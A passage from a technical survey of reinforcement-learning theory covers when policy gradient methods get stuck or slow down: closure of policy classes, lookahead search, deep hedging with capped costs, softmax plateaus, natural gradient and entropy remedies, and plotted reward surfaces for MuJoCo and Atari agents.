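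Linear-quadratic control is a standard engineering model for keeping a system near a target with little control effort. The state s and action a are lists of continuous values, the next state is As + Ba for fixed matrices A and B, and the penalty is quadratic in both s and a. Some linear policy a = θs, where θ is a matrix, is known to be optimal.

A version with one number for the state and one for the action shows why linear policies are closed. Let the next state be s + a, the reward −(s² + a²) and γ = 0.9. Under the policy a = −ks the state shrinks by a factor of 1 − k at each step, and the return from s is −Ks², with

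K = (1 + k²) / (1 − 0.9(1 − k)²).

Policy improvement looks for the action that maximises −(s² + a²) − 0.9K(s + a)². This is a downward-opening parabola in a, with its top at

a = −[0.9K / (1 + 0.9K)] s.

The improved action is again a fixed multiple of s, so the improved policy is linear. Starting from k = 0, where K = 10, successive improvements give k = 0.90, 0.62 and 0.59, the last of which is the optimum to two decimals. The parabola has only one stationary point, so the one-step condition also holds.

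In this small version the return is concave in k. With several state variables it may not be, and it was unclear whether gradient ascent would find the best θ. Bhandari and Russo credit Maryam Fazel and colleagues with showing in 2018 that it does, under some technical conditions. That proof worked directly with the formulas available for linear systems. Bhandari and Russo's newer argument uses closure and the parabola to show that there are no bad stationary points. It covers stable linear policies, those whose total penalty stays finite from every starting state, and it requires starting states that vary in every direction.

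In optimal stopping, an agent receives one offer after another and decides when to accept. A threshold policy accepts any offer above a level set for the current market condition. Policy improvement produces a policy that accepts an offer whenever it exceeds the expected value of waiting. This is also a threshold policy, so this class is closed under policy improvement too.

Closure is unnecessary if the task has a fixed number of periods and the policy has separate parameters for each. The policy class then only has to contain an optimal policy, and the one-step problem must have no bad stationary points when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The parameters for the last period affect only that period, so at a stationary point they must be optimal. Given that, the parameters for the period before must also be optimal, and so on back to the first. The argument works only if some episodes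 start late in the task. Bhandari and Russo apply it to a seller who restocks up to a target level in each period. Sumit Kunnumkal and Huseyin Topaloglu had already proved in 2008 that a gradient-like method finds the best targets, but their proof was more intricate.

### What neural policies lack

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that improves its behaviour in one state usually alters its behaviour in others. Its policy class is therefore not closed in general, like the class with one shared parameter. The one-step problem can also have bad stationary points, because its objective is not concave in the network's weights. The starts may not be exploratory either, especially outside a simulator.

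Many networks use a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, which creates a further difficulty. The best policy usually gives some actions probability zero, and a softmax reaches zero only as its parameters go to infinity. Bhandari and Russo point out that J then typically has no stationary points, so a theorem about stationary points gives no useful guarantee. Adding a small penalty for near-certain choices restores the guarantee in the finite case, but the guarantee applies to the penalised objective rather than to J.

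They also prove a bound for classes that are only approximately closed. Let ε be the largest amount, over all policies in the class, by which the best one-step change within the class falls short of the best one-step change of any kind. If the one-step condition still holds, every stationary point satisfies

best normalised return − J(θ) ≤ κε / (1 − γ).

The constant κ measures how well the starting distribution covers the important states. It is at most the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. In the two-state problem, the best policy spends 95% of its time in the right state, and the probability of starting there is one half, so κ is at most 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

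For the shared parameter, the bound is loose. The worst shortfall over the class is about 0.67, at the valley floor, so the bound is 1.9 × 0.67/0.1, or nearly 13. All normalised returns in this problem lie between −2 and 0, which makes this bound uninformative. However, the proof uses only the shortfall at the stationary point itself. At "always left" this is 0.055, the gain the agent misses in the right state, and the bound becomes 1.9 × 0.055/0.1 ≈ 1.05, compared with a true gap of 0.95. A one-step error that looks negligible can therefore correspond to a large loss, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies it by ten here and by a hundred when γ = 0.99.

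Bhandari and Russo expect flexible classes such as deep networks to be approximately closed, plausibly because a large network can represent very different behaviour in different states. But calculating ε would mean examining every policy the network can express, and the bound still assumes that the one-step problem has no bad stationary points. The bound is therefore a reason to expect that more flexibility should help neural policies, but it doesn't guarantee a good result from any particular training run.

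### Looking several steps ahead

Exploratory starts are often unavailable. A self-driving car, for example, can't begin training runs in the middle of every possible emergency. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that looks further ahead instead. Ordinary policy gradient computes an action's value as if the agent followed its current policy afterwards. With a lookahead of depth m, the method computes the value as if the agent made the best possible choices for the next m steps and then returned to its current policy. It uses these values in place of Q_π and otherwise updates the probabilities in the same way.

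In the two-state problem, suppose all episodes start in the left state, each state has its own parameter, and the policy is "always left". Staying is worth −10 at every lookahead depth up to 3. Going right is worth −11.9 with no lookahead, −10.91 at depth 1, −10.02 at depth 2 and −9.22 at depth 3. So at depth 3 the method starts to raise the probability of leaving the left state, without having visited the right one. The return falls at first because the agent still tends to come straight back from the right state and is penalized for both moves.

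Koren and colleagues prove that every policy that is stationary at lookahead depth m is also stationary at depth m − 1, so the worst stationary policy never gets worse as the lookahead deepens. With unlimited depth, only optimal policies are stationary. These results hold even if the method updates only the states that the current policy visits. They apply to policies with separate probabilities for each state, so they don't cover the shared parameter θ or a neural network.

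The paper's own example is a ladder of five states with a reward of 1 for going right at the far end and 0 everywhere else. If an agent starts at the near end and always goes left, its policy gradient is exactly zero. It stays stuck with lookahead depths up to 3 and reaches the reward at depth 4. On a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth +10 and two traps worth −10, ordinary policy gradient with a small step size learned to avoid the traps by staying in its starting corner, while lookahead of depth 1 or more found the goal. On a randomly generated problem with ten well-connected states, lookahead made almost no difference.

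The paper leaves open whether some finite depth always removes every bad stationary policy. The authors suspect the necessary depth depends on features such as how many steps separate the states.

According to the paper, the computation needed for lookahead grows linearly with the depth m. Each level of depth requires one pass through all states and actions, which is quick for a ladder of five states but requires a complete table of rewards and transitions. If the agent can only try out sequences of actions, the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. With ten actions and a depth of 20, there are 10²⁰. Koren and colleagues list a version that learns from samples and works with large state spaces as future work. The theorem therefore removes the need for exploratory starts but requires knowing the rewards and transitions, and someone who knows these for a small problem can already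 compute the best policy by policy iteration.

### Hedging with capped trading costs

A financial example has a bad peak for a different reason. An investor who has sold an option may have to pay out when it expires, and holds shares to offset that risk. In deep hedging, neural networks choose how many shares to hold at each date, and gradient ascent trains them on simulated prices. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can stop at poor strategies when trading costs are capped.

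Suppose each trade costs 0.25 per share up to a maximum of 0.05, so shares beyond the first 0.2 are free. Suppose also that being x shares short of the ideal holding carries a penalty of 0.18x², and that the investor is 0.6 shares short. Buying nothing gives a total of 0.065. Buying 0.2 shares gives 0.079, made up of a 0.029 penalty for the remaining shortfall and a 0.05 trading cost. Buying all 0.6 gives only 0.05. A small purchase raises the total, so a gradient method that starts at buying nothing never reaches the better choice of buying all 0.6.

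Maggiolo and colleagues prove two theorems about when such valleys can occur. The first concerns Q*, the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose trading costs are convex, meaning each extra share costs at least as much to trade as the one before, and the investor's utility is a concave, increasing function of final wealth. Then Q* is concave in the number of shares, so it has no false peaks in any state.

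The second theorem connects Q* to the reward surface. If Q* has no false peaks in any state, a continuous path leads from every continuous policy to an optimal one, and the return never falls along it. The proof builds this path by improving the last date first and working backwards. Conversely, if the action is a single number and Q* has two separate peaks in some state, the reward surface has separate peaks for at least one choice of starting states. Both results are about the space of policies. A path through that space may not correspond to an uphill path in a network's weights, and the return may stay level along parts of the path through policy space, so training is not guaranteed to succeed even when Q* has no false peaks.

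The paper also calculates Q* for small markets that break the assumptions of the first theorem. Q* has two peaks when the trading cost is capped, and also when the investor has a quadratic utility, which penalises gains as well as losses. Limits on the investor's cash can split the permitted holdings into separate ranges, and small steps cannot cross from one to another. These numerical examples show that the assumptions matter, but not how often real markets violate them.

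In one experiment, the share price moved among nine values and the investor adjusted the holding five times, with the same capped cost as above. The market was small enough to calculate Q* exactly, and Q* had two peaks at the first trade. Deep hedging ended at the better peak in about 26% of 100 training runs. An alternative based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching ahead with the help of neural networks, did so in every run. In a larger market with nearly continuous prices, deep hedging reached the better peak in about 13% of runs and the alternative in about 97%. Maggiolo and colleagues suggest that the peak deep hedging reaches depends on its random initial weights.

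Two simpler tests in the paper are harder to interpret. In both, the agent had to learn five actions from a reward with two peaks. Deep hedging found all five in only 10% of runs in one test and in none in the other. But the appendix describes deep hedging's training loss as the squared distance from the correct action, which has a single minimum. If that description is right, something other than a false peak caused these failures.

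The hedging problem has a bad peak because the policy specifies one exact holding in each state and can only change it by passing through all the holdings in between, not because states share a parameter. A policy that gives a probability to each of 20 permitted holdings can shift probability directly from "buy nothing" to "buy 0.6". If each state has its own probabilities and starts are exploratory, Bhandari and Russo's result for finite problems rules out bad peaks. The agent would still have to try the larger purchase often enough to learn its value.

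The AlphaZero system's better results took more computation. Both methods trained for 150,000 episodes in the standard set-up, but AlphaZero also ran 25 search simulations per episode. Maggiolo and colleagues concede that its complexity limits its use with many assets, where deep hedging remains more practical. Random restarts would be a simpler remedy. If one run finds the better peak 26% of the time, the best of ten runs finds it about 95% of the time. If one run finds it 13% of the time, about 22 runs are needed for the same chance.

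## Choices and chains where gradient ascent nearly stands still

A reward surface without bad peaks can still have regions so flat that gradient ascent takes impractically long to cross them. Softmax policies produce such regions even when the task is a single choice among three options and gradient ascent uses the exact gradient.

### The softmax gradient of a single choice

A softmax policy keeps a score θ(a) for each option a and turns the scores into probabilities:

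π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)),

with the sum over all options b. Raising the score of one option increases its probability and takes probability from all the others. Differentiating π(b) with respect to θ(a) gives π(a)(1 − π(a)) if b is a, and −π(a)π(b) if it is another option. The expected reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b), where r(b) is the reward of option b, so

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

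Gradient ascent raises the score of every option that is better than the policy's average. The increase is proportional to the option's current probability, so a rare option gains little however good it is.

Suppose the policy almost always picks the second-best of three options. Its average reward is 0.892, and the slopes are:

| Option | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
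| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.0078 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.0089 |

B's score rises about seven times as fast as A's. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so A becomes less likely at first, even though it is the best option. Expected reward still increases because C also loses probability.

C causes the problem by pulling the average below 0.9, which makes B better than average. If A and B were the only options, the average would be above 0.9 and B's score would fall from the first step.

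With a step size of 0.4, the probability of A drops from 0.01 to about 0.0055 over the first 1,200 steps. A becomes more likely than B only after about 5,000 steps. If B's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, A would take more than 400,000 steps to overtake B.

The policy is on a plateau and not at a peak, because shifting probability from B to A would increase the expected reward immediately. The gradient also never reaches zero. The reward of A is always above the average and that of C always below it, so at every step the score of A rises and the score of C falls. The ratio of A's probability to C's therefore keeps growing. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove for three options that the best one has passed its lowest probability by the time this ratio reaches

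(r(B) − r(C)) / (2(r(A) − r(B))).

Here the threshold is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the ratio starts at 1.

The same paper shows that a small change in the starting policy can greatly slow gradient ascent. In its example, three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and two starting policies each give the worst option a probability of 0.94. When the best option started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, gradient ascent was close to the optimum after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it moved towards the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

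### Guarantees of reaching the top eventually

In a task with many states, a softmax policy can keep a separate score for every action in every state. The slope then has an extra factor:

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is again the share of time the agent spends in state s, and the advantage A(s, a) takes the place of the reward minus the average. An action gains score slowly if the agent rarely takes it or rarely visits the state.

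Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that gradient ascent on these scores nevertheless converges to the best policy if the gradients are exact, the step size is small enough, and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. But every nearly deterministic softmax policy, good or bad, has a gradient close to zero, so a small gradient does not show that the policy is good.

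The proof first shows that the return from each state never falls, so it must approach some limit. Suppose some action were still better than the policy's average in this limit. Its probability would have to shrink to zero, because otherwise the gradient would not vanish. Some of the scores would then have to grow without bound, and the paper shows that this is incompatible with how gradient ascent changes them.

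The theorem gives no rate. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

Mei and colleagues then supplied a rate. For a single choice and a step size of 0.4, the gap to the best reward after t steps satisfies

r(best) − J ≤ 5 / (c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in the run. If the policy starts by choosing uniformly among K options, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. From the start in the table, c is about 0.0055, so the bound guarantees a gap of 0.05 only after some 3 million steps, compared with the 5,000 or so that gradient ascent actually takes.

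The paper proves a similar result for many states, with c now the lowest probability of the best action in any state at any step. The gap again shrinks as 1/t, but c depends on the task and the starting point and is generally hard to work out in advance. If c is 10⁻¹⁰, a guarantee proportional to 1/c² has no practical value. The paper also proves that the gap eventually shrinks no faster than 1/t, so a better proof could improve only the constants.

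### A chain where each state waits for earlier ones

A long route to the reward can make gradients tiny. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain with H + 2 states and four actions in most of them, where the agent starts at one end and finds a reward only at the other. The parameters are the action probabilities. If the chain is long enough and the policy picks the correct action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient's length is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000 this is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, too small to distinguish from rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, although the return is at least 125 below the best possible. Second derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to leave flat regions don't help.

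Algorithms built for exploration solve this chain with a moderate number of samples. Exploratory starts would also remove the obstacle, as in Bhandari and Russo's row of states. But Li, Wei and colleagues showed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) that gradient ascent can be far slower even with such starts.

Their theorem gives softmax policy gradient several advantages. Gradients are exact, episodes are equally likely to start in any state, the initial policy chooses uniformly among the actions, and no state has more than three of them. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any discount factor γ above 0.96 and any sufficiently large number of states |S|, there is nevertheless a task on which the method needs at least

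(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the gap to the best return, averaged over all states, down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and η is the step size, which must be below (1 − γ)²/5. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. It sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound grows faster than exponentially as the agent looks further ahead.

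The task is built around a numbered chain of states. In state 1 and state 2 the agent chooses between a reward near +1 and one near −1, after which the episode effectively ends. Each later state s offers three actions:

- Stopping pays about 0.5 and ends the episode.
- Going on pays nothing and leads towards state s − 1. This is the best action, worth nearly 1 if the agent also acts well in the states that follow.
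- Gambling pays slightly less than stopping but has a small chance of leading towards state s − 2.

On the way to another numbered state, the agent passes through a state where it can stop for about 0.5 or continue.

At first, the agent acts at random everywhere, so going on from state s is worth less than 0.5 and its score falls. Once the policy in state s − 2 has improved enough, gambling becomes better than stopping, but the score for going on keeps falling until the policy in state s − 1 has improved too. By then the probability of going on is tiny, and the policy in state s is on a plateau like the one in the three-option example. The longer the wait, the lower this probability becomes and the longer the climb afterwards.

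The first two states are slow for a different reason. The task contains many identical copies of each, so the agent spends only a tiny share of its time in any one copy, and the slope for that copy is correspondingly small. These two states take at least about |S|/η steps to converge. Each later state's convergence time is at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places earlier. If state 1 takes a million steps, then, ignoring constants, state 3 takes at least a billion, state 5 about 3 × 10¹³ and state 7 about 2 × 10²⁰. A chain whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) repeats this growth often enough to produce the double exponent.

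The task is easy for a method that is given the rewards and transitions. Policy iteration would carry the correct values back along the chain in at most about two rounds per numbered state. The slowness therefore comes from gradient ascent on softmax scores, and it occurs even though the surface has no bad peak and a run can start in any state.

The lower bound shows that knowing training converges in the limit gives almost no information about how long it will take. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks are nearly this slow, since Li and colleagues chose the rewards so that, from state 3 onwards, the policy would at first move away from the best action. They also leave out the constants' values, so the formula doesn't give a step count for a particular γ.

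### Natural policy gradient and entropy

The plateau arises because the slope for each action includes its probability. Natural policy gradient removes this factor. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a change in each parameter alters the policy's probabilities. Where a large change in the scores barely affects behaviour, the method takes a larger step. For softmax policies with separate scores, the update simplifies to

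new θ(s, a) = old θ(s, a) + η A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

π(a | s) and d(s) no longer appear. In the three-option example, A's score now gains 0.1η on B's at every step. With η = 0.4, A overtakes B after about 115 steps instead of 5,000.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient comes within ε of the best return in at most

2 / ((1 − γ)²ε)

steps, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy starts uniform and the step size is not too small. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, nor on how well the starting states cover the task. For the chain of Li and colleagues with γ = 0.97 and rewards rescaled to this range, it gives about 63,000 steps. Li and colleagues see this contrast as helping to explain the practical success of two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, which derive from natural policy gradient. However, the bound assumes that the program knows the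 exact advantage of every action, including actions it almost never takes.

Entropy regularisation instead changes the objective, adding the policy's entropy, weighted by τ, to the return. For a single choice, this amounts to adding −τ log π(a) to the reward of each option, which gives a large bonus to options the policy rarely picks. With τ = 0.1 in the three-option example, A and C each get a bonus of 0.46 and B gets only 0.002. The slope for A becomes 0.0056 and the slope for B becomes −0.0011, so A gains on B from the first step.

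Mei and colleagues prove that under gradient ascent the gap on this modified objective shrinks exponentially, in proportion to e^(−Ct) for some constant C > 0. They present entropy as an aid to optimisation, separate from the more common explanation that it encourages exploration. But C again depends on the smallest probabilities that occur during the run, so exponential convergence can still take a long time.

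The modified objective also has a different optimum. For a single choice, the best policy has probabilities proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). In the example, this policy chooses A only 73% of the time with τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.02, it chooses A 99.3% of the time, but the bonus for rare options is one fifth as large. One remedy in the paper is to use the entropy bonus until A is the most likely option and then switch it off. The paper's bound on the length of the first phase grows as e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ for τ = 0.02.

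Agarwal and colleagues had used a harsher penalty, which goes to infinity as any probability goes to zero. With it, they proved that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and a measure of how well the starting states cover the task.

In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) prove that the exponential rate extends from finite tables to continuous states and actions when the scores are linear in given features of the state and action. The result requires that the regularised action values can also be written in terms of those features, up to an amount that depends only on the state. It does not cover deep networks, which learn their own features.

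### Leaving out the options that cause the trap

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) keeps the objective unchanged but multiplies each option's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the option's "delight", which is its advantage times −log π(a). For rare options, the method keeps most of the term if the advantage is positive and removes nearly all of it if the advantage is negative. In the limiting case, it drops every term with a negative advantage.

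In the three-option example, the limiting case removes the term for C. The slope for A becomes 0.0010 and the slope for B becomes −0.0009, so the agent no longer strengthens B merely because C is bad.

The paper proves convergence to the best policy when each state has separate scores and all states stay reachable. It also bounds the time needed to leave the neighbourhood of a suboptimal option. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of that option's probability to the best option's, but it is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all the other options. If that total falls from 2% to 0.02%, the bound increases more than a hundredfold. The new method's advantage is clearer when rewards are close. In simulations with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, its escape time grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ, while that of ordinary policy gradient grew considerably faster.

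Sharing parameters between states can undo the benefit. In a counterexample from the paper, an agent lands in one of two states with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the probability p of acting in both. Acting gives a reward of 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and not acting gives 0. Ordinary policy gradient correctly drives p to zero. The filtered method suppresses the large negative term and settles near p = 0.12, where the average reward is about −5 per episode.

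A test with a neural network was more encouraging. Mei and Osband first trained the network to give the same wrong answer for every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it on rewards for correct answers. After 10,000 steps of the second phase, ordinary policy gradient had a higher error the longer the bad pretraining had lasted, while the filtered method's error hardly changed. The test covered only one kind of task, in which choices had no later consequences, so it does not show how the method would do on something like the chain.

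### Committing to the wrong option

The comparison between ordinary and natural policy gradient reverses when the program has to estimate rewards from its own choices. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, study a single choice where the agent samples one option per step and sees its exact reward. To estimate all the rewards without bias, the program divides the observed reward by the probability of the sampled option and counts the others as zero. Natural policy gradient then adds

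η r(a) / π(a)

to the score of the sampled option a and leaves the other scores alone. If all rewards are positive, whatever the agent happens to choose becomes more likely, including bad options.

In the three-option example with η = 0.4, each choice of B adds about 0.36 to its score, so the combined probability of A and C shrinks by roughly 30%. This combined probability adds up to only about 0.07 over an endless run of B choices, so the agent has about a 94% chance of picking B forever. With exact gradients, the same method needed 115 steps to prefer A.

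Ordinary policy gradient adds only η(1 − π(a)) r(a) to the score of the sampled option, an amount that shrinks as the option becomes more likely. While the agent keeps choosing B, the probability of the alternatives therefore falls in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Mei and colleagues prove that the method still converges to the best option, although the plateau can make convergence very slow.

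The "committal rate" measures how quickly a method commits to an option it keeps sampling. If the agent samples the same option forever and the total probability of the others shrinks as 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. It is 1 for ordinary policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. A method is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse option. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that never changes its policy also meets it.

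A trade-off follows for methods that commit to the best option and to at least one worse option at the same rate, provided that choosing the best option every time leaves it at least as likely as any other sequence of choices would. Such a method can either be certain of reaching the best option, at a rate no better than 1/t, or have some chance of converging faster, but not both. Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is why TRPO and PPO can give very different results from different random starts. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the paper does not analyse the limits that PPO places on each update and assumes rewards without noise.

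Independent runs reduce the risk, as random restarts do in hill climbing. But if the initial policy strongly favours the wrong option, each run may have only a small chance of finding the best one.

Another remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward before each update. If the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, choosing any option other than the best lowers that option's score, but setting such a baseline requires knowing those rewards in advance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's own expected reward as the baseline can be enough to make sampled natural policy gradient converge to the best option. In the example, this baseline is initially 0.892, so the first choice of B raises its score relative to the others by only 0.003, compared with 0.37 without a baseline. As B approaches certainty, the baseline approaches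 0.9 and further choices of B add almost nothing. The paper suggests that baselines' effect on how quickly the policy commits to an option may matter more than their usual justification, which is that they reduce the variance of gradient estimates.

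## Simulated robots and Atari games: what measured reward surfaces look like

A neural network that controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game can have many thousands of parameters. Researchers have plotted parts of these networks' reward surfaces and tested how training proceeds on them.

### Plotting a slice of the surface

To make a plot, choose a policy with parameters θ₀ and two directions d₁ and d₂ in parameter space. Then measure

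J(θ₀ + x d₁ + y d₂)

on a grid of values of x and y. The result is a two-dimensional slice through the surface, with the chosen policy at its centre. Most of the plots in Sullivan and colleagues have 31 × 31 points with 200,000 game or simulator steps at each, or about 190 million steps per plot. Their largest plot, for the Atari game Solaris, took more than 16 billion.

The directions are usually random, but their lengths should take the scale of the weights into account. In many networks, multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A random change of fixed size would then affect two identically behaving networks very differently. Sullivan and colleagues therefore scale each part of the random direction to the size of the corresponding group of weights, a technique from research on image classifiers. *Visualizing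 Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also plots a slice along two chosen directions, but its surface shows the error of a network that predicts returns.

A slice can make a saddle look like a peak. Suppose a stationary point of a surface with 10,000 parameters curves down in 9,900 directions and up equally strongly in the other 100. The reward rises along any of those 100 directions, but a random direction mixes all 10,000. The surface therefore curves down along nearly every random direction, about 98% as strongly as it does along the 9,900, and a random slice would show a smooth hilltop.

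Slices can also make peaks look isolated when they are not. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, note that a path of equal height outside the slice may connect them. They sample many random directions d instead and measure the return a small distance α on either side of the policy:

J(θ₀ + αd) − J(θ₀ − αd) ≈ 2α × (slope along d)

J(θ₀ + αd) + J(θ₀ − αd) − 2J(θ₀) ≈ α² × (curvature along d).

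If the return falls on both sides in every sampled direction, the policy is probably near a peak. The researchers used this test on policies with hundreds of parameters and acknowledge that it would probably miss important directions in larger policies.

### Hills, plains and spikes in 27 environments

Sullivan and colleagues plotted reward surfaces for 27 environments: five simple control tasks, ten tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and twelve Atari games. They trained an agent on each with PPO and centred the plot on the best policy the agent reached. The plots therefore show the surface around a trained policy rather than around the policy at the start of training.

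Environments that researchers consider easier tended to have larger, smoother hills. In the simple control tasks, a broad hill or plateau of high reward often filled the whole plot. Atari games with frequent rewards or easy exploration, such as Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, also had large, smooth hills.

The reward surfaces of games with sparse rewards looked different. Pitfall! was mostly flat with several deep pits. Private Eye had a large region of zero reward and a much higher peak far from the trained policy. Montezuma's Revenge, known mainly as an exploration problem, had short, noisy spikes. Freeway, by contrast, had a single smooth hill surrounded by flat regions of different heights, and its agent learned a nearly optimal policy.

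Some of the spikes may be measurement noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of each point averaged 65% of the mean return, compared with less than 1% in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart. If the surface were flat and the errors normally distributed, the highest of 961 points would still appear about three times as high as the average. The plot is therefore good evidence that rewards in this game are rare and variable, but weak evidence that any particular spike is a real peak.

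To test whether the plots depended on the training run, the researchers repeated them 18 times for each of four environments (Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge), training a new agent each time. The surfaces for a given environment looked very similar. This suggests that training tends to end in similar-looking regions, but it doesn't rule out better regions elsewhere.

Changing the reward can also change the surface. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) reports a smoother surface in a lunar-landing task with frequent rewards than with sparse ones, though its plots show the policy's training loss rather than return.

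### Cliffs along the gradient

With thousands of parameters, random directions are almost at right angles to the gradient, so random slices show little about the surface in the direction of training. Sullivan and colleagues therefore also estimated the policy gradient from a million steps and measured returns along it. They found occasional cliffs in almost every environment. The most extreme were in easy tasks such as CartPole, while returns along the gradient in the harder Atari games were mostly flat and noisy.

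They then tested whether cliffs affect training. They selected 12 policies where the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient, and where this fall was at least a quarter of the full range of returns in the plot. They compared these with 12 other policies. They trained from each policy with PPO and, separately, with A2C, an older policy gradient method that lacks PPO's limit on how much an update benefits from changing an action's probability. In each trial, they trained on 2,048 steps of experience and measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after.

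Across eight combinations of step size and batch length, the average changes in return were:

| Method | At cliffs | At other policies |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost reward at cliffs in all eight settings and gained reward elsewhere in seven, so the cliffs are not just an artefact of plotting. PPO avoided large losses but hardly improved anywhere, so the test doesn't show that it can keep learning while avoiding cliffs. Some step sizes were deliberately unusual so that updates would reach the cliff. The paper doesn't establish how often cliffs harm well-tuned training or which part of PPO protects against them.

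A newer measurement suggests that PPO's updates can still be risky. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) started from a trained policy, applied a single update from each of many batches, and measured the return after each one. For PPO, the standard deviation of these returns was 799 on the two-legged robot Walker2D and between 106 and 265 on the other three robots. Sullivan and colleagues report averages over many trials and policies, which can stay close to zero even if individual updates cause large gains and losses.

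Jabs and colleagues reduced the spread on Walker2D to 196 by predicting the whole distribution of returns with a network and penalizing states where extreme returns are likely. But the same method increased the spread on HalfCheetah from 265 to 413.

### How well sampled gradients match the true one

An agent in ordinary training has far less data for each update than the million steps used for the cliff plots. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared gradients estimated from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a typical number at the time, with a "true" gradient estimated from ten million. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

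The match was poor, and it got worse on harder tasks and later in training. The similarity was sometimes zero or negative. The agents still kept improving, and Ilyas and colleagues could not fully explain why.

One possible reason is that errors from different batches partly cancel. Suppose each estimate has a similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient, and the true gradient stays roughly constant over 100 updates. The useful parts of the updates add up to 100 times the useful part of one update, while the errors, if independent, add up to only about ten times one error. The total movement has a similarity of about 0.7 to the true gradient. This doesn't work if the gradient changes quickly or the errors share a bias.

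PPO and its predecessor TRPO climb the reward surface indirectly. They maximise a surrogate objective, which uses data from the previous policy to estimate how good a nearby policy would be. Ilyas and colleagues found that this surrogate matched the true reward fairly well early in training but much less well later. They consistently found cases where PPO's update lowered the true reward, even when the update used far more data than usual.

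Too few samples can also make a smooth surface look rough. The reward surface for a simulated humanoid robot looked jagged when each point was averaged over few episodes, but fairly smooth when each was averaged over many.

### Chaotic dynamics and missing gradients

On some tasks, the reward surface itself is rough, so more samples don't remove the roughness. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, can make the surface so irregular that it has no gradient.

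If two runs start a tiny distance δ apart, after t steps they are about δe^(λt) apart. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. With discounting, the difference at step t can change the return by an amount proportional to

δ(γe^λ)^t.

If γe^λ is below 1, these effects shrink over time and their sum is proportional to δ. If it is above 1, they grow until the runs are as far apart as the task allows. This happens when λ exceeds −log γ, meaning that differences double in fewer than about 7 steps for γ = 0.9, or fewer than 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

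The paper has a simple example that isn't chaotic but has the same exponential growth. In a slightly modified version, the state s is a number between −1 and 1 that starts at 0, and the reward at each step is −|s|. The policy chooses the action 2s + b, and the next state is that action, limited to the range from −1 to 1. If b = 0, the state stays at 0 and the return is 0, the best possible.

If b is one millionth, the state roughly doubles at every step and reaches 1 after 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the return is about −83, compared with a worst possible return of −99. Reducing b to one billionth improves the return only to about −75. Nearly all of the gain lies within a billionth of the best policy, so gradient ascent would need extremely small steps to reach it. If γ were below 1/2, the loss would shrink in proportion to b.

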